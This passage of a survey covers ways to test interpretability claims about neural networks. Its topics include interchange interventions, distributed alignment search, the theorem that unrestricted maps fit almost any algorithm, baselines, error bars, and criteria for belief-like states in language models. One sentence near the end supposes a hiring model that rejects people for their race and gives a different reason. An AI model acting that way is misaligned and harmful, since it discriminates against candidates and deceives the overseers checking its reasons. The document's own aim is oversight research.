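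CAE evaluates a given mapping and cannot by itself rule out one contrived to pass. It can also miss rare errors if it uses too few samples. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from a broken one. But in a test of a false ranking rule that fails only if the first number in a list is the smallest, longer lists needed proportionally more interventions. If an error affects one intervention in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

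CAE gave sensible scores to explanations that are only approximately right. For a thin gas, the errors of both gas laws were 0.052 or less. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law grew steadily, while the Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the particles, stayed accurate up to higher densities. Both failed almost completely in a dense gas. Each evaluation used only ten samples.

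### From simulated systems to language models

Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, a compiled transformer that ranks three numbers, and it is a poor stand-in for a language model. The mapping covers only its inputs and outputs, so its broken versions don't test whether a metric can detect a wrong claim about an intermediate variable, which is the test needed for a hypothesis about belief.

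There is also little evidence for the noise test. Most of the systems have no unmapped components, so the test has nothing to change. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the two-bit adder has any, so the gene network is the only clear case besides the two purpose-built experiments. In the adder and the half-adder, the researchers declared wires or circuit nodes internal, which exempted them from the test.

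A hypothesis about belief leaves almost all of a language model's components unmapped. Overwriting them all with noise would destroy the model's ability to process grammar and the question, so true and false hypotheses would both fail. Researchers would have to decide which components to exempt without a circuit diagram. The only activations they know to represent "rain" are those produced by reports of rain, so they could not sample low-level states as CAE requires.

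The underlying problem does carry over to language models because they also have second paths, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the circuit's three main name-copying heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

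A backup head can be harder to find than g, which is active on every input. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component when each component is measured only in the intact network. Adding noise to a dormant backup while the main heads still work would have no effect either. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, and checks whether the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. In eight other language models, adding the components it selected improved circuits more than adding random ones.

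Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such heads become active only when the main heads are disabled. They argue that the heads are counterweights, which already oppose the main signal in ordinary runs. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like a repair. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fitted this account. If the account is right, the second path is already active in ordinary runs, and a test has a better chance of finding it without first disabling the main heads.

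The conflict between decisions and margins also appears in comparisons of circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in partly artificial networks with known mechanisms. They scored each circuit by KL divergence from the intact network's output distribution. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network. They counted the pairs in which the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the network's answers less often.

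With resampled activations, reversals occurred in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the language models, and in 0.7% to 16.3% in the networks with known mechanisms. For circuits that automatic search methods had found in the language models, the range was 13.2% to 24.4%. The replacement values mattered even more on some tasks. On a task about comparing years, the share of reversals rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the KL score came from runs that used zeros instead of resampled activations.

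Geng and colleagues treat agreement on answers as the standard and conclude that the KL score picks the wrong circuit. But they also resampled activations when measuring agreement, so that score describes an altered network too. In some reversals, a circuit matches the network's probabilities well but gives a different answer because the choice between answers is close. Someone who wants to explain the network's confidence could reasonably prefer that circuit.

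The altered surroundings do contribute, however. Geng and colleagues took 100 persistent reversals and restored selected signals from the intact network. In 96 of them, the other circuit then had the better KL score. Because they chose both the cases and the signals, this result shows that unmapped components can cause such reversals, but not how often they do.

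## How freedom in choosing the mapping inflates scores

Every score described so far depends on an alignment map. Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they usually search for the one with the highest score and report that score. A wider search makes it easier to find a map that fits, whether or not the network works in the hypothesized way.

### Distributed alignment search

The standard search method is distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed it for networks that spread each variable over many neurons. DAS trains a rotation R of a layer's activation space until a few of the rotated coordinates carry the variable. If h is the layer's vector of activations, one training step goes like this:

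1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both vectors to get Rh_base and Rh_source.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh_base with those of Rh_source.
3. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R slightly to make the predicted output more probable.

The network's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher chooses k beforehand.

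Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with another small network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Copying H₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" where the high-level model predicts "true". One swap of H₂ fails in the same way, so the IIA is 30/32, or 93.75%. Rotating the coordinates back makes all 32 swaps succeed. In this case the search has found real structure in the network, because the rotation undoes what the weights do.

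On the matching puzzle with two pairs of objects, DAS found components for the two verdicts with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. The hypothesized variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the component DAS found could be split into two parts that each represented one of the words, so it held the information needed to determine entailment rather than the result. The components in the matching puzzle could not be split this way. A Belief component with a perfect score might likewise represent the wording of the weather report rather than the forecast.

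A score is also weaker evidence when researchers searched for the component that maximizes it than when they chose the component in advance. Suppose a component is unrelated to the hypothesized variable, and each swap has a 50% chance of matching the prediction. In a test of 20 swaps, that component has only a 0.13% chance of scoring 85% or more. But if a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated components and reports the best, there is a 72% chance that at least one scores that well. DAS searches over far more candidates, since choosing a single direction in a layer of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 small, means setting 767 free parameters.

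Researchers guard against lucky fits by training the map on some swaps and testing it on others. This doesn't help if the map has learned to do the task itself, because it will produce the right answers on new swaps too.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the same task. They allow any invertible map on each layer, not just rotations. As in an ordinary interchange intervention, the swapped values have to come from actual runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

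- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
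- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They also prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, satisfies the second with probability 1 if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof constructs the map in two stages, starting with ordinary runs. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can assign each pattern a code number and put a version of that number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, and so determines the value of every high-level variable.

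The second stage deals with swaps. After a swap, one coordinate has the source's code and the leftover coordinate still has the base's code. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations that aren't already taken. The two codes determine what the algorithm would output, and the map picks activations that lead to that output, which exist by the third assumption.

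With 100 weather reports and one variable, for example, there are 9,900 swaps between different reports. The map could be a table with one entry for each swap, such as "for report 17 into report 42, use activations that produce *yes*". Every swap would succeed, but the algorithm would be in the table rather than in the network. An unrestricted search would therefore always include a map with a perfect Belief component for any network that meets the five assumptions.

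### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a program picks the best ones to swap.
- The linear map is a rotation or reflection, as in DAS.
- The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, or RevNet, which can bend the activation space in complicated ways but can always be undone. More layers and more neurons make it more powerful.

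The first task was the matching puzzle. Each object was represented by four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, hypotheses about the verdict on one or both pairs fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to indicate where the network computes the verdicts. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80%.

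Accuracy for a third hypothesis, that the network merely stores the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map, no better than for a component with no influence. The network had not lost the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it stayed below 55% even on those swaps. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was too small for the map their proof describes.

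The second task was IOI, tested on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis had one variable, which records whether the first or second name in the sentence is repeated. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a RevNet the hypothesis reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. Training lowered the score for the two smallest models, possibly because their activations became harder to tell apart.

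The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. If an input were swapped with itself, an untrained network would still give any wrong answer it gave before. But such swaps are rare in a random sample, and on all others the map can supply the right answer.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was close to perfect only at the end.

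Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless they also assume something about how networks encode information. They call the choice of assumption a dilemma because a linear map may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while a non-linear map may find variables that aren't there. Arad and colleagues' warning about the flexible maps in the benchmark competition concerns the second risk.

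### Rocks, programs and an idle variable

Philosophers know this problem as the triviality objection. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that under a loose enough mapping, any physical system implements any computation. A rock passes through a series of states as it warms up, and someone could label each state in turn as the next step of a program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider Sutter and colleagues' theorem a stronger version of the objection, because it applies even to accounts that require the right results under interventions.

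They also give an example in which the trouble is visible in a few lines. Call the two verdicts in the obvious algorithm for the matching puzzle B₁ and B₂, with an output of 1 if they are equal. In a rival circuit, D₁ also records whether the first pair matches, but it has no effect on anything. D₂ computes the complete answer from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Now translate the rival's variables as follows:

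B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

If both pairs match, D₁, D₂ and the output are all 1. Setting D₁ alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. But under the translation, setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1 sets both D₁ and D₂ to 0. The output then changes to 0, as the obvious algorithm predicts. The algorithm's predictions are correct for every intervention, so the rival circuit passes the abstraction test with a variable for the first pair, even though the only part that records whether the first pair matches has no effect on the output.

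Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the rival circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Someone who knows the translation can set either variable without disturbing the other and will always predict the output correctly. They think the intuition that it doesn't really implement the algorithm comes from a judgement about what makes a good explanation.

That answer is harder to accept for belief, because a belief must be one state with both the right causes and the right effects. In the rival circuit, D₁ depends on the first pair alone, as B₁ should, while D₂ has the effect on the output, and only the translation combines them. If one component of a language model registered the forecast and an unrelated one controlled packing, most people would not call the two components together a belief that it will rain, even if some translation let them pass every swap.

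### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of translations, such as all rotations or all invertible maps. A network implements an algorithm relative to a class if some translation in that class turns the network into a system of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. An IIA of 95% with a rotation therefore supports a different claim from an IIA of 95% with an eight-layer RevNet. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't name a correct class. They expect it to vary with the kind of system and the task.

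Most researchers choose linear maps, which are strict enough to exclude the rival circuit. If the circuit's values are written as +1 and −1, two swaps can both change B₁ from +1 to −1 but require opposite changes in D₂. In the first, D₂ is +1 in both base and source and has to fall to −1. In the second, D₂ is −1 in both and has to rise to +1. The difference between source and base is the same in the two cases, so a linear map adds the same amount to D₂ each time and can't lower it in one case and raise it in the other.

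Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on trained networks. The task has three comparisons, P, Q and R, and the answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to follow the first formula step by step and another to follow the second, and then tested both formulas on each. The results at the layer where they had trained the variables were approximately:

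| Network trained to use | Formula tested | IIA with linear map | IIA with RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | The same | 100% | 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 65% | 100% |

The right formula scored higher both times with the linear map, but the formulas scored nearly the same with the RevNet. This is good evidence for linear maps, but the researchers had trained the variables into separate neurons, where a linear map would easily recover them.

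Networks not trained in this way may encode variables differently. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. Language models represent days of the week in a circular pattern and numbers in a helix. But a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. A practical reason they give for expecting linear encoding is that later parts of a system can easily use information in that form.

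Sutter and colleagues find the linear results on IOI intuitively appealing, since the score tracked the model's own progress, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map may have learned part of the task too, because its IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

### Pathways the network does not normally use

Even a rotation can find a component that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has to report a fact r, which is +1 or −1. Its activation e carries r and determines the answer. A second activation, c, also equals r but has no effect on the output. A third, d, is 0 on every ordinary input but would affect the output if it changed. The network answers "yes" if

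z = e + 2d

is above zero. Now swap the direction halfway between c and d, and leave e alone. If r is −1 on the base input and +1 on the source, c differs by 2 and d doesn't differ at all. The part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction adds 1 to both c and d. So c goes from −1 to 0, d goes from 0 to 1, and z goes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as it should if the direction carried r. The reverse swap works too, and the IIA is 100%.

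Yet c has no effect and d carries no information. Swapping either one alone, or both in full, changes nothing. Swapping along the halfway direction works because it uses the information in c to push d to a value that d never normally has.

Makelov and colleagues called this sort of result an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. They argued that swapping a subspace, as DAS does, can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable. Wu and colleagues replied that the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causation. Sutter and colleagues, summarizing the exchange, note that Jørgensen and colleagues later made the second point too. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply,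 so the disagreement is evidently not between rival groups.

Both sides are partly right about the example. If causation is defined by interventions, the halfway direction does control the answer. But it is irrelevant to how the network reports r on ordinary inputs, because the network uses e for that. A causal role consists of typical causes and effects, so a pathway that only an experimenter can activate is poor evidence for one.

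Researchers can check for this by swapping the larger space around the component, which has no effect in the example, and by looking for activations outside their normal range after a swap. The noise test that Méloux and colleagues proposed in 2026 would also reject the halfway direction, because noise in the rest of the layer would disturb d. But it would reject the true hypothesis about e for the same reason.

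### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The same question arose with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and scoring it by how short a description of the data it allowed. Sutter and colleagues report that this debate was never settled.

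Penalising complex maps requires choosing how much accuracy to deduct for added complexity, and the theory of causal abstraction does not determine that amount. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 90% and an eight-layer RevNet has 100%. A penalty of one percentage point per RevNet layer would favour the RevNet, and a penalty of two points would favour the linear map. Reporting the score for each level of complexity avoids this choice and is more informative. In the IOI experiment, for example, the trained and untrained models both reached 100% with a large RevNet, but only trained models did so with a small one.

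### New inputs

The theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on inputs it wasn't trained on. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize this point most, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, a child who solves the matching puzzle by comparing two verdicts should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

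They also find it somewhat reassuring that the contrived maps are hard to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. But RevNets failed only for the hypothesis about storing the first object. For the other hypotheses, they learned maps that worked on new inputs.

Scores depend heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but the names had appeared in training, and untrained models scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they could no longer align the hypothesis with an untrained model, apparently because the map had depended on particular names. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

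Testing on new inputs solves only part of the problem. In the matching puzzle and the task with two formulas, the researchers drew the objects at random from a continuous range, so practically every test object was new. RevNets still scored over 80% on untrained networks and made both formulas fit the same network. A map that has learned to compare any two objects will pass a test with new objects of the same kind. An informative test needs cases where the network should behave as hypothesized but a map that had only learned the training task would fail.

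Some learned maps fail on new data even when the method is linear, as Li and colleagues found in 2026 with a component for a city's language. For the umbrella hypothesis, a researcher could train the map on forecasts of rain and questions about packing, then freeze it and test it on differently worded reports and the question about wet pavements. A map that had only learned when to produce "umbrella" would fail on the pavement question.

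## Baselines, rival models and error bars for a score

An IIA of 90% is hard to judge on its own, even if the component is a simple linear subspace and works on new inputs. A component with no influence might score almost as well, a different hypothesis might score better, and another sample of swaps might give 80%.

### Agreement without a swap

Many swaps shouldn't change the answer. In the umbrella task with evenly mixed forecasts and wishes, only a quarter of Belief swaps should change the packing decision. A researcher who swapped nothing, and compared the network's ordinary answers with the high-level model's predictions, would therefore find 75% agreement. Call this floor f. A simple correction, meant as an illustration rather than an established measure, is

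corrected score = (IIA − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 75% and the IIA is 90%, the corrected score is 15/25, or 60%. A component with no influence gets 0%, and one whose swaps bring the IIA below f gets a negative score. The question about wet pavements, which depends only on the forecast, has an f of 50%, so an IIA of 90% gives a corrected score of 80%.

The corrected score still combines two kinds of failure, missing required changes to the answer and making unwanted ones. A component could score 60% by making no unwanted changes but only 60% of the required ones, or by being right on 90% of the swaps that should change the answer and 90% of those that shouldn't. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately removes the ambiguity. In the small Boolean network with an IIA of 81.25%, for example, f is also 75%, so the corrected score is only 25%. Half of the swaps that should change the answer succeed,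 as do 22 of the 24 that shouldn't.

### Four ways to check a price

A floor shows whether a hypothesis beats doing nothing, but not whether it beats other hypotheses. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compared four hypotheses about Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave the price of an item and told Alpaca to say yes only if the price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

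All four high-level models solve the task perfectly, so input-output tests cannot separate them. Wu and colleagues looked for each model's variables with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large the component should be. They estimated a floor by swapping randomly chosen subspaces:

| High-level model | Intermediate variable | Random floor | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
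| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | About 50% | 90% |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus: is it below the upper limit? | About 50% | 86% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | About 60% | 70% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | About 60% | 72% |

A score of 72% looks poor next to 86% and 90%, and against a floor of 60%, though on its own it might pass for a rough but respectable account of what Alpaca does. With the random floors as f, the corrected scores for the four hypotheses are 80%, 72%, 25% and 30%. The good hypotheses scored highly only at particular layers and words, while the poor ones had middling scores almost everywhere.

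The two leading models are compatible, since a network that checks both limits also checks the lower one. The left-boundary model probably scores higher because it specifies less of the computation. Wu and colleagues also found that aligning several variables at once lowered scores slightly.

The low scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The search covered seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and, apart from one control position, only the prompt from the price onwards. The limits come before the price, so Alpaca could have computed the midpoint at a position the search skipped. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent, and that they could only test the hypotheses they had thought of.

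The successful components carried over to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained the left-boundary component on $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its IIA was 95%. For the model with both boundaries, IIA was still 83% when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

### The network's own accuracy

If the high-level model never makes a mistake, the network's own mistakes lower the IIA. Alpaca's 85% accuracy is therefore a rough ceiling, and an IIA of 86% is about as high as one could expect. The IIA can exceed this ceiling because a swap can also correct a mistake. If Alpaca misclassifies a price very close to the lower limit, a swap can replace that result with one from an easier case. Wu and colleagues give this kind of explanation for scores above task accuracy.

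When they kept only the inputs that Alpaca got right, the IIA of the model with both boundaries rose from 86% to 88%. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, it was 71%. They consider this impressive because task accuracy on those inputs was zero, and suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. But zero is the wrong baseline for a yes-or-no question. Swapping a component that has no influence leaves Alpaca's wrong answer unchanged, and that answer matches the causal model's prediction whenever the swap should have reversed the right answer. If half of the swaps should reverse it, the baseline is 50%.

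Researchers can avoid the ceiling by discarding inputs that the network gets wrong, as Li and colleagues do. But when the hypothesis is about belief, the discarded inputs may include the cases in which the network has a false belief. Researchers can instead use a high-level model that also predicts the network's mistakes. Such a model could score 100% even if the network is often wrong.

### Random subspaces and random networks

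Replacing the learned rotation with a random one at one position in Alpaca's layer 10 lowered the IIA of the causal model with both boundaries from 83% to 53%, so the search had clearly found a better subspace than an arbitrary one. This control cannot show whether the search found the variable in the network or learned the task itself, so Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights.

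The best IIA on the random network was 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The search could find subspaces that made the random network produce "dog" and "give" just as well as "yes" and "no". When Wu and colleagues changed the prompts or moved the component to a second random network, the IIA fell to 0%. These results support the Alpaca findings, but only for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained networks, so a control has to use the same search as the main experiment.

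*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for turning this control into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. In the same spirit, a researcher can run the whole search on m random networks and count the number b that score at least as high as the trained one. The usual p-value is then

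p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A p-value as low as 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. Other controls are more specific, such as randomizing a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on what that block learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all do it. Comparing against random networks therefore can't replace comparing against rival hypotheses of the kind Wu and colleagues tested.

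### Sampling error

An IIA of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 independent swaps and about two with 1,000. But swaps that share inputs are not independent. Twenty weather reports yield 380 ordered pairs, and a single strange report affects 38 of them. The bootstrap gives a better estimate of the margin by repeatedly drawing a new set of reports at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The protocol in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) specifies 10,000 such resamples. It also names two main comparisons in advance and gives each a 97.5% interval, so the chance of an error in either is nominally at most 5%.

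Researchers rarely report error bars for circuits, according to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, they found that the effect of patching one connection varied widely from prompt to prompt. When they resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, they often got substantially different circuits.

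Ordinary error bars also assume that the researcher decided how many swaps to run before seeing any results. Suppose a component's true IIA is 80%. In a test fixed at 100 swaps, it has less than a 1% chance of scoring 90% or more. If the researcher checks the score after every ten swaps and stops as soon as it reaches 90%, there is a 38% chance of stopping after the first ten.

Choosing test pairs after seeing the results biases the score. Dropping pairs where the network and the causal model disagree overstates the fit. Searching for such pairs understates it, but is still useful because it finds errors that a random sample might miss.

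### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers error bars that allow for both early stopping and hunting. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. The true score θ is the average over all of them. After each test, the method gives an interval C_n for θ, with the guarantee that

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

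For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Since the guarantee covers every n at once, the researcher can check after each swap and stop at any time.

The simplest version starts from a standard formula for a fixed number of tests, in which the margin of error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

After 1,000 swaps, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee replaces the error allowance δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all possible values of n. This widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points.

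A second version gives much narrower intervals by treating the test as a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next result, Y, will be above or below m. After n results the gambler has

K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where λ is the size and direction of each bet. If m is the true score, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler does reach $20. To rule out an IIA of 90%, the gambler bets on success. At the largest bet allowed, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough. A failure at that bet leaves only 55% of the money, which takes about 12 further successes to win back.

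A researcher who tests likely failures more often than they occur in the stated population needs to weight the results to estimate accuracy over that population. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10% of the population and always fails, while all other swaps succeed. If half of the tests use the failing kind, the raw score is 50%. Weighting those tests by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to the true 90%.

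Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network rather than readable hypotheses. One of them kept the 256 of the 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this model's estimated IIA was 99%. The betting version needed 64 swaps to certify that the true value was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same model's IIA was 69%, and none of the compressed networks could be certified at 90%.

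Asiaee also restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each set recovered between 96% and 97% of the logit difference on average, and the betting version certified at least 90% recovery for every set within 118 tests. These results give little evidence about which heads belong in the circuit, because even the set of three passes. The scores are also capped at 100%, which hides sets that overshoot.

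In simulations, the intervals contained the true score at least as often as their stated confidence level, even when they were checked after every ten tests. But searching for failures did not reduce the number of tests needed on average. To show that a compressed network's IIA was below 70%, the better search strategy needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a score just above 90%, it needed 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

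Asiaee points out that the method certifies a score but doesn't show that it was the right score to use, so a map that has learned the task itself could still pass. A researcher who tests 1,000 components and reports the best should also correct for that selection by dividing δ by 1,000, which widens the margin in the fixed-sample formula by about 70%.

### Which circuits passed

An earlier attempt at formal testing came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They objected that a circuit's faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a reference point, and devised three strict tests:

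- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of ten percentage points from an even split.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the whole network.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

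The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs. The other four each perform one task: repeating sequences (induction), completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object (IOI), choosing a later year (greater-than), and filling in variable names in a program's documentation (docstring).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
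|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. Yet both were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the network, so a circuit can be far better than chance and still fail every strict test.

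The passes are less informative than the failures. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a bad circuit can pass when there is too little data to reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

### Cutoffs in practice

Researchers often choose round numbers as cutoffs and seldom explain them. Asiaee certifies scores at 90%, 95% and 99% without giving a reason. Shi and colleagues require a circuit to beat 90% of random circuits but let the user choose the figure. ACDC, a program that searches for circuits, has a threshold for how much a connection must matter, and Shi and colleagues note that its creators tried a range of values instead of defending one. Li and colleagues don't explain why they set the threshold for their buckets at 98%. They call an IIA of 78% clearly above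 chance but far from sufficient, without saying what would be sufficient.

In some recent work, researchers set the rules before they saw the results. *ObserverBench* (2026) required 95% accuracy on a copying task before testing any interventions. The first run reached 92.97%, so the researchers stopped it and started again with new prompts and the same cutoff. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes swaps along directions fitted on other data, with no adjustable strength to increase after a weak result.

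Fixing a cutoff in advance prevents researchers from moving it to suit the outcome, but it doesn't justify the value they chose. The intended use gives a better reason for choosing a particular value. For example, someone who can tolerate one wrong prediction in a hundred needs a score of at least 99% on the kinds of swap that matter to them. A cutoff for calling a component a belief would have to be justified by the definition of belief.

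## Testing whether an internal state occupies the belief role

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like: the state should be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model should use it. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model has such a state.

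### Why look inside

People usually work out what someone believes from what she says and does. An economist can offer her a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet she takes. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this works badly for language models, which can't receive the dollar, might not care about it, and act almost entirely through text. But experimenters can read and change every activation, and each new conversation starts from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose searching for an internal tag that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to compute its output.

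They also want a way to check what models say about themselves, because a model that interviews job candidates might reject people for their race and give a different reason.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a common objection by arguing that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next word, because a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because this helped them reproduce. Similarly, a language model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

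### The four conditions

Accuracy means that the state's values match the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since whoever controls the training data could fill a model with false ones. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs would explain a model's success. Testing for truth restricts the questions to settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

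A state is coherent if it assigns the same value to a claim and its rewording, and opposite values to a claim and its negation. It should also handle compound claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't accept both claims or reject both. But coherence is a weak condition on its own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might satisfy it nearly as well.

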